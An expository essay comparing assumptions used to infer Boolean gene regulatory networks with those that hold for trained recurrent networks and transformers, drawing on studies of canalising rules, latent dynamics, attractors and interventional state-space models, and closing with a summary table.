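A gene's activity is continuous, but the Boolean description works well enough if most measurements are clearly high or clearly low. Discrete descriptions work for some trained networks but not others. When Koul and colleagues rounded their agents' hidden states to discrete codes, the Pong agent was hardly affected, but the Breakout agent lost most of its score.

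Even if a network has discrete states as a whole, its single neurons may not. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, trained a recurrent network to remember two bits, which pulses on two input channels could change. They restricted the recurrent weights to the form

W = (1/N)(m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ),

where N is the number of neurons and each m and n contains one number per neuron. The neurons' activities r then influence each other only through two weighted averages, κ₁ = n₁·r/N and κ₂ = n₂·r/N, called latent variables. In the plane of these two variables, the network has four stable points, one for each combination of bits.

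Suppose the latent variables κ₁ and κ₂ each settle at 1 or −1, and a neuron responds to them with weights 1 and 0.8. Its activity, tanh(κ₁ + 0.8κ₂), is 0.95, 0.20, −0.20 or −0.95. If we call the neuron "on" whenever its activity is positive, as we might with a gene, we keep the sign of κ₁ but lose the sign of κ₂, so we have to find the latent variables before we make anything discrete.

Brains seem to have the same property. In long recordings from animals, single neurons change what they respond to while the population continues to represent the same information. Dinc and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation, where the latent dynamics stayed stable even after almost all neurons had changed. In this respect, circuits of neurons resemble trained networks more than gene networks.

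### Few regulators per component

*A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues, 2020) covers 132 Boolean gene networks that experts had built by hand, with 5,698 genes in total. The team found them by searching more than 30 million abstracts and reviewing 1,666 publications. Genes had 2.37 regulators on average. The average for a single model ranged from 1.18 to 5.49 and did not grow with the number of genes in the model. The collection later grew to around 160 models, according to Iowa State University's *Bolstered by Undergraduate Research, New Study Guides Model-building for Gene Regulatory Networks*.

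In a fully connected network, by contrast, every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer or time step. The earlier argument that a few hundred random states are enough to identify a large gene network does not apply here, because it assumed that two competing rules involve at most four genes. In a recurrent network of 64 on/off neurons, two competing rules may involve all 64, which have about 18 quintillion possible on/off patterns.

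Some inference programs are built to assume that only a few inputs affect each output. In *Boolformer*, d'Ascoli, Renard and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to read pairs of inputs and outputs and write a matching formula with "and", "or" and "not". The version for incomplete, noisy data accepts up to 120 variables, but at most six of them can affect the output. A second version, which receives the full truth table, found exact formulas for a majority vote among up to five inputs but failed with more. A neuron with equal weights and a threshold at half its inputs computes the same vote. Its weights and threshold are a short description, but a formula made of logic gates becomes long as inputs are added.

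However, a trained network may depend on only a few latent variables, even though each neuron has many inputs. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) cites several studies in which the recurrent weights of trained networks had approximately low rank, as in the two-bit example, with a rank roughly proportional to the dimension of the task. Each latent variable then depends on only a few others, so a method that first finds these variables, as MIPS is meant to do, may still be able to use the assumption.

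### Rules that one input can settle

A Boolean function is canalising if one of its inputs has a value that fixes the output regardless of the other inputs. For example, "B and (C or D)" is canalising because the output is 0 whenever B is off. If B is on, the output is 1 whenever C is on, and if C is off, the output equals D. A function is nested canalising if all its inputs can be ordered in this way, so that each has a value that fixes the output when the earlier ones have not. "At least two of B, C and D" is not canalising, because no single input can fix the output.

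Few functions have this property. Of the 65,536 functions of four inputs, 3,514 are canalising, and only 736 use all four inputs and are nested canalising. Yet most of the rules that Kadelka and colleagues collected were nested canalising, including many with a large number of inputs. Only 1.3 per cent of the regulators activated a gene in some situations and repressed it in others, which supports the restriction to monotone rules in RE:IN and its successors. For three activators, the monotone and nested canalising restrictions are nearly equivalent. Of the nine monotone rules that use all three, only "at least two of the three" is not nested canalising.

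Such rules also affect how disturbances spread. Suppose every gene has k regulators and a random rule. If we flip one gene, each gene it regulates changes at the next step with probability one half, so k/2 genes differ on average. If this average is above 1, disturbances grow and the network is called chaotic. If it is below 1, they die out and the network is called ordered, and a network at exactly 1 is called critical. With 2.37 regulators per gene and random rules, the average would be about 1.2. But if each gene follows an "and" of three inputs, flipping one input changes the gene only when the other two are on. With random inputs, this has probability 1/4, so the average is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75.

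Most of the 132 models had a value close to 1, which Kadelka and colleagues call the strongest evidence so far that gene networks operate between order and chaos. They suggest that a cell has to resist noise but also respond to lasting changes. *Random Boolean Network Models and the Yeast Transcriptional Network* applied two kinds of rules to the measured wiring of yeast. Random rules gave networks on the edge of instability, and nested canalising rules made them much more stable.

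These figures describe models that people built, so they may partly reflect how people write rules. A modeller who writes "on if B or C is present, unless D is" has chosen a nested canalising rule, perhaps without meaning to. Modellers also look for networks with the right stable states, which may favour stable rules. Some published rules contain mistakes. In 129 rules, at least one listed regulator has no effect, and one rule with twelve inputs always gives 0. Kadelka and colleagues cannot test whether their collection is representative, and they say well-studied processes and species are likely to be overrepresented.

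### Threshold units as models of genes

A threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs and switches on if the sum is high enough. It is the closest Boolean equivalent of an artificial neuron, and modellers often use it for genes when they don't know the real rule. *Critical assessment of the ability of Boolean threshold models* compared two common versions with the rules in the largest collection of expert-built models. In the "01" version, an inactive regulator adds nothing to the sum, so a gene with three activators switches on if any of them is active. In the "Ising" version, an inactive activator lowers the sum, so at least two of the three must be active.

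The Ising rules matched fewer of the experts' rules exactly but agreed with them better on average. Both versions did worse on complex rules. Threshold networks reproduced the dynamics of small models with few regulators per gene, but generally failed for large or highly connected ones. *Simple threshold-based Boolean rules fall short in capturing biological regulatory network dynamics* reaches a similar conclusion about majority rules that also count the gene's own activity.

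An artificial neuron could still compute the experts' rules, because training can give each input its own weight, whereas the simple versions give every regulator the same one. With weights of 2 for B and 1 each for C and D, and a threshold of 3, one unit computes "B and (C or D)" exactly. The same approach works for every nested canalising rule. The difficulty is that a unit with many inputs can also compute a vast number of functions that do not resemble any rule in the collection.

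Gene networks seem to be near-critical, but we can't assume that trained networks are too. In a network of on/off units that each follow the majority of 101 inputs, no single input can settle a unit's output, and flipping one input matters only if the other 100 are evenly split. In random states this happens about 8 per cent of the time, so flipping one unit changes about eight units at the next step, far above the critical value of 1. This calculation does not show that trained networks are chaotic, because a trained network visits only some of its possible states and training may make it stable there.

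### Attractors with and without feedback

Biologists often treat a cell type as an attractor of the gene network, so they can use measurements of mature cells as constraints without seeing how the cells developed. The two-bit network also stores its memory in attractors, but those attractors depend on the input. When Dinc and colleagues added a steady input to one channel, two of the four stable points disappeared. A researcher who lists a trained network's attractors therefore has to say which input was present.

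Other trained networks store memories without settling into a stable state. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* analyses a simple model of recalling a stimulus. If training favours small weights, the solution has rank 1 and stores the stimulus along a single direction. If training favours low activity, the network temporarily amplifies the stimulus and spreads it over many directions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) presents networks that solve standard tasks without stable points or slow dynamics near them. A solver needs whole trajectories from such a network, because stable states alone would provide little information.

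A single pass through a transformer ends after its last layer, so it has no attractor, but attractors can appear if the output becomes the next input. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) asked language models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. A sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases, but the models soon alternated between a few recurring versions. This happened with several models, text lengths and prompts. Changing the sampling settings, or switching prompts or models partway through, disturbed the cycles only slightly.

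The cycle is a property of the whole loop, including the instruction to paraphrase. Like a cell's stable states, it covers only a few of the transitions the system can make. Two models that end in the same cycle may respond to other texts quite differently.

### Timing and noise

Genes respond at different speeds, and Kadelka and colleagues list several sources of randomness in gene regulation, including small numbers of molecules and random changes in how DNA is packed. *On the underlying assumptions of threshold Boolean networks* (Tran, McCall and colleagues, 2013) discusses how to add different decay rates and irregular response times while keeping the rule that the next state depends only on the current one. If the order in which genes update is unknown, a candidate network only has to be able to produce the data, as with RE:IN.

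In a trained network, software updates all neurons of a layer together and the layers in a fixed order. Some recurrent networks learn a separate time constant for each neuron, but their neurons still follow a common clock. The same input gives the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences, and when a language model samples words at random, the researcher can record the choices or switch the randomness off. So one clear mismatch is enough to reject a candidate meant as an exact description of the network. But researchers can't tell from the clock when the steps of an algorithm take place, because a transformer can combine many automaton transitions in parallel.

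### Different solutions from repeated training

RE:IN assumes that all experiments concern the same network. This is exactly true for copies of one trained network, whereas two cells of the same type can differ. However, it may be false for two networks trained separately in the same way. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions to the same task. These solutions fell into a handful of classes, based on a simplified description of the networks' dynamics. A network's activity on familiar inputs partly predicted its class, so an experimenter might identify the class without testing unusual inputs.

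*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures in networks that had learned to switch between rhythms. One feature, a relatively independent group of neurons for the slow theta rhythm, appeared in most training runs, while other features varied. The paper compares this with degeneracy in biology, where circuits with different structures perform the same function. It recommends statistical tests over many runs to distinguish consistent features from those that arise by chance in a single run.

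The differences also affect interventions. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) trained networks of 64 neurons to store three bits, produce a sine wave, or add up inputs selected by a context signal, with three runs for each task. It then removed individual couplings between directions in the hidden space. Many removals did little harm, but the safe ones varied by task and run, and no coupling was safe to remove in every case.

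Networks trained in separate runs may follow different rules. If we pool their data, a solver may find no consistent model, or one that describes none of the networks, even though each network follows simple rules. The comparison with brains is uncertain for the same reason. Training usually favours simple, low-rank solutions, while a brain that has to save energy might rely on solutions with low activity and complicated connections.

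### What researchers can record and change

Most recordings of a brain cover a small part of it. Dinc and colleagues studied how this affects the reconstruction of dynamics in a simplified model with two stable states. As long as the recorded neurons were a small fraction of the total, the error in the reconstructed dynamics was proportional to τ/√N, where τ is the timescale of the latent variable and N is the number of recorded neurons. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many neurons, and reconstructing a process ten times slower with the same error takes a hundred times as many. They conclude that a few thousand neurons may be enough to read out what a brain region currently represents, but that predicting its activity over seconds may require millions.

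Interventions in biological networks are incomplete, as Chevalier and colleagues found when they tried to silence two genes. Electrical stimulation of the brain can spread to neighbouring cells and disturb the recording. An artificial network allows complete recordings and exact, repeatable interventions.

Complete access to a trained network makes many more experiments possible, but Méloux and colleagues' small networks still had thousands of explanations. An exact intervention can also put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, so the effect may be weak evidence of how the network normally operates.

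### Accurate predictions from a wrong mechanism

d'Ascoli and colleagues also applied Boolformer to the dynamics of gene networks. Scores for such predictions can be misleading if genes change slowly compared with the interval between measurements. Suppose each gene changes in 5 per cent of the steps. A program that always predicts "nothing changes" is then 95 per cent accurate without containing any rule. A model that predicts every change correctly, but also predicts a false change in 6 per cent of the other cases, scores only 94.3 per cent. A fair test compares each model with the "nothing changes" prediction, or scores the changes separately.

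*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) shows that even the true circuit can predict neural activity poorly when its input is missing. The paper uses a simulated zebrafish larva that responds to moving stripes and whose circuit is fully known. The task was to predict the activity of 36 neural units over the next 256 milliseconds. Without the signals from the eyes, the true circuit predicted less accurately than a simple baseline that assumed constant activity. The circuit's activity decayed to rest, while the fish's activity continued because the fish could still see the stripes. With the signals included, the true circuit's error fell to the limit of numerical precision.

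The researchers then had a language model write and improve hundreds of candidate programs. The best program's average error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods, but it failed on a pattern of stripes that was not in the training data. It also got the wiring wrong, because it predicted one group of neurons mostly from that group's own past, when in the true circuit the group receives its signals from an earlier group.

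In a second search, the researchers told the language model which connections existed, but not their strength or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best program now recovered the correct signs and relative strengths and performed much better on the new pattern. Its error in connection strengths was more than 30 times smaller. However, these data had no missing neurons, and real recordings would be harder.

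A model can also represent the right hidden variables but have the wrong rules for changing them. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on the classic equations for a nerve impulse, in which the voltage across the cell's membrane depends on three hidden variables, n, m and h, that control the flow of ions. They trained models only on simulated currents and voltages, then fitted a function to recover n, m and h from each model's internal state and the voltage.

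In experiments that controlled the voltage, the translated value of m was almost perfect, with an R² above 0.99 (1 is a perfect match), though the voltage alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976. For the rate at which m changes, the average R² was only between 0.11 and 0.30, depending on the size of the model. When the researchers applied the same test to the true equations rewritten in different coordinates, the rates matched with an R² of at least 0.97, so a flaw in the test does not explain the low scores.

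Part of the explanation is that m changes quickly. An error e in the value of m adds an error of −e/τ to its rate of change, where τ is its time constant. If the value is off by 0.01, the rate is off by 0.1 per millisecond when τ is 0.1 milliseconds, but by only 0.002 per millisecond when τ is 5 milliseconds. A second error in the rate, from the learned dynamics and the translation, can cancel the first or add to it. Because a state can be recovered accurately while its changes are not, a classifier that reads an automaton's state from a network's activations does not establish that the network follows the automaton's transitions.

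Interventions can help to find the right dynamics. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) consider a system whose variables we cannot observe directly. From observations alone, we may be unable to tell the true variables from mixtures of them, because a model can adjust its other parts to compensate. If an experimenter forces one variable to a value that doesn't depend on its past, the other variables still depend on theirs, which distinguishes the forced variable from the rest. Tolle and colleagues prove that such interventions identify the variables up to order, scale and a constant shift if, for every pair of variables, at least one intervention affects exactly one of the two. The proof also assumes a certain kind of noise and that the system visits all of its possible states.

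One study tested a new nonlinear model on three theories of how a brain makes decisions. Evidence might push activity away from a single resting point, add up along a line, or tip activity into one of two stable states. The three mechanisms can produce the same recordings, but with simulated interventions the model recovered all three. An earlier linear model given the same interventions merged the two stable states into one, because a linear system cannot have two separate stable states.

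In further simulations, the accuracy of the recovered variables rose from near chance without interventions to near its maximum with about 600. Varying the strength of the interventions helped more than varying their timing. The most common measure of success, how well a model reconstructs the recording it has just read, stayed near its maximum even when the recovered variables were wrong. A better measure was how well the model predicted the rest when given only the starting state.

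The nonlinear model also predicted responses to electrical stimulation better than the linear one in recordings from a macaque's prefrontal cortex. In one human patient, its predictions for a stimulation site absent from training correlated with the recording at 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model, but that site was only 3.5 millimetres from one in the training data. Nobody knows the true latent variables of either brain, so these results are evidence that the nonlinear model predicts better, not that its mechanism is correct.

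### The assumptions side by side

Researchers have occasionally tested methods from neuroscience on artificial systems. Lueckmann and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied standard analyses of brain data to a microprocessor and failed to recover its known logic. But the evidence on gene networks and trained networks comes mostly from separate literatures that use different methods, so some of the differences in the table may reflect the methods as well as the networks.

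| Assumption | Biological network | Trained network | Effect on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components are on or off | Roughly true of many genes, less so of neurons | Sometimes true of the whole hidden state, but not necessarily of single neurons | Find the latent variables before making them discrete |
| Few inputs per component | 2.37 regulators per gene in hand-built models | Often every neuron in the previous layer, though there may be few latent variables | Searching for small sets of regulators fails, so use the weights or latent variables |
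| Simple update rules | Mostly nested canalising in hand-built models | Weighted sums of many inputs | Short logical formulas may not exist for single neurons |
| Attractors reflect function | Cell types as stable states | True of some recurrent networks, but a transformer needs its output fed back | Use whole trajectories as well as stable states |
| Irregular timing and noise | Common in gene regulation | Fixed clock and almost exact repetition | One mismatch can reject an exact model, but layers need not match an algorithm's steps |
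| All data come from one network | Approximately true of similar cells | Exact for copies, often false across training runs | Analyse each run separately before looking for common features |
| Limited access | Partial recordings and imprecise interventions | Complete recordings and exact interventions | Many more candidates can be tested, but several explanations may remain |
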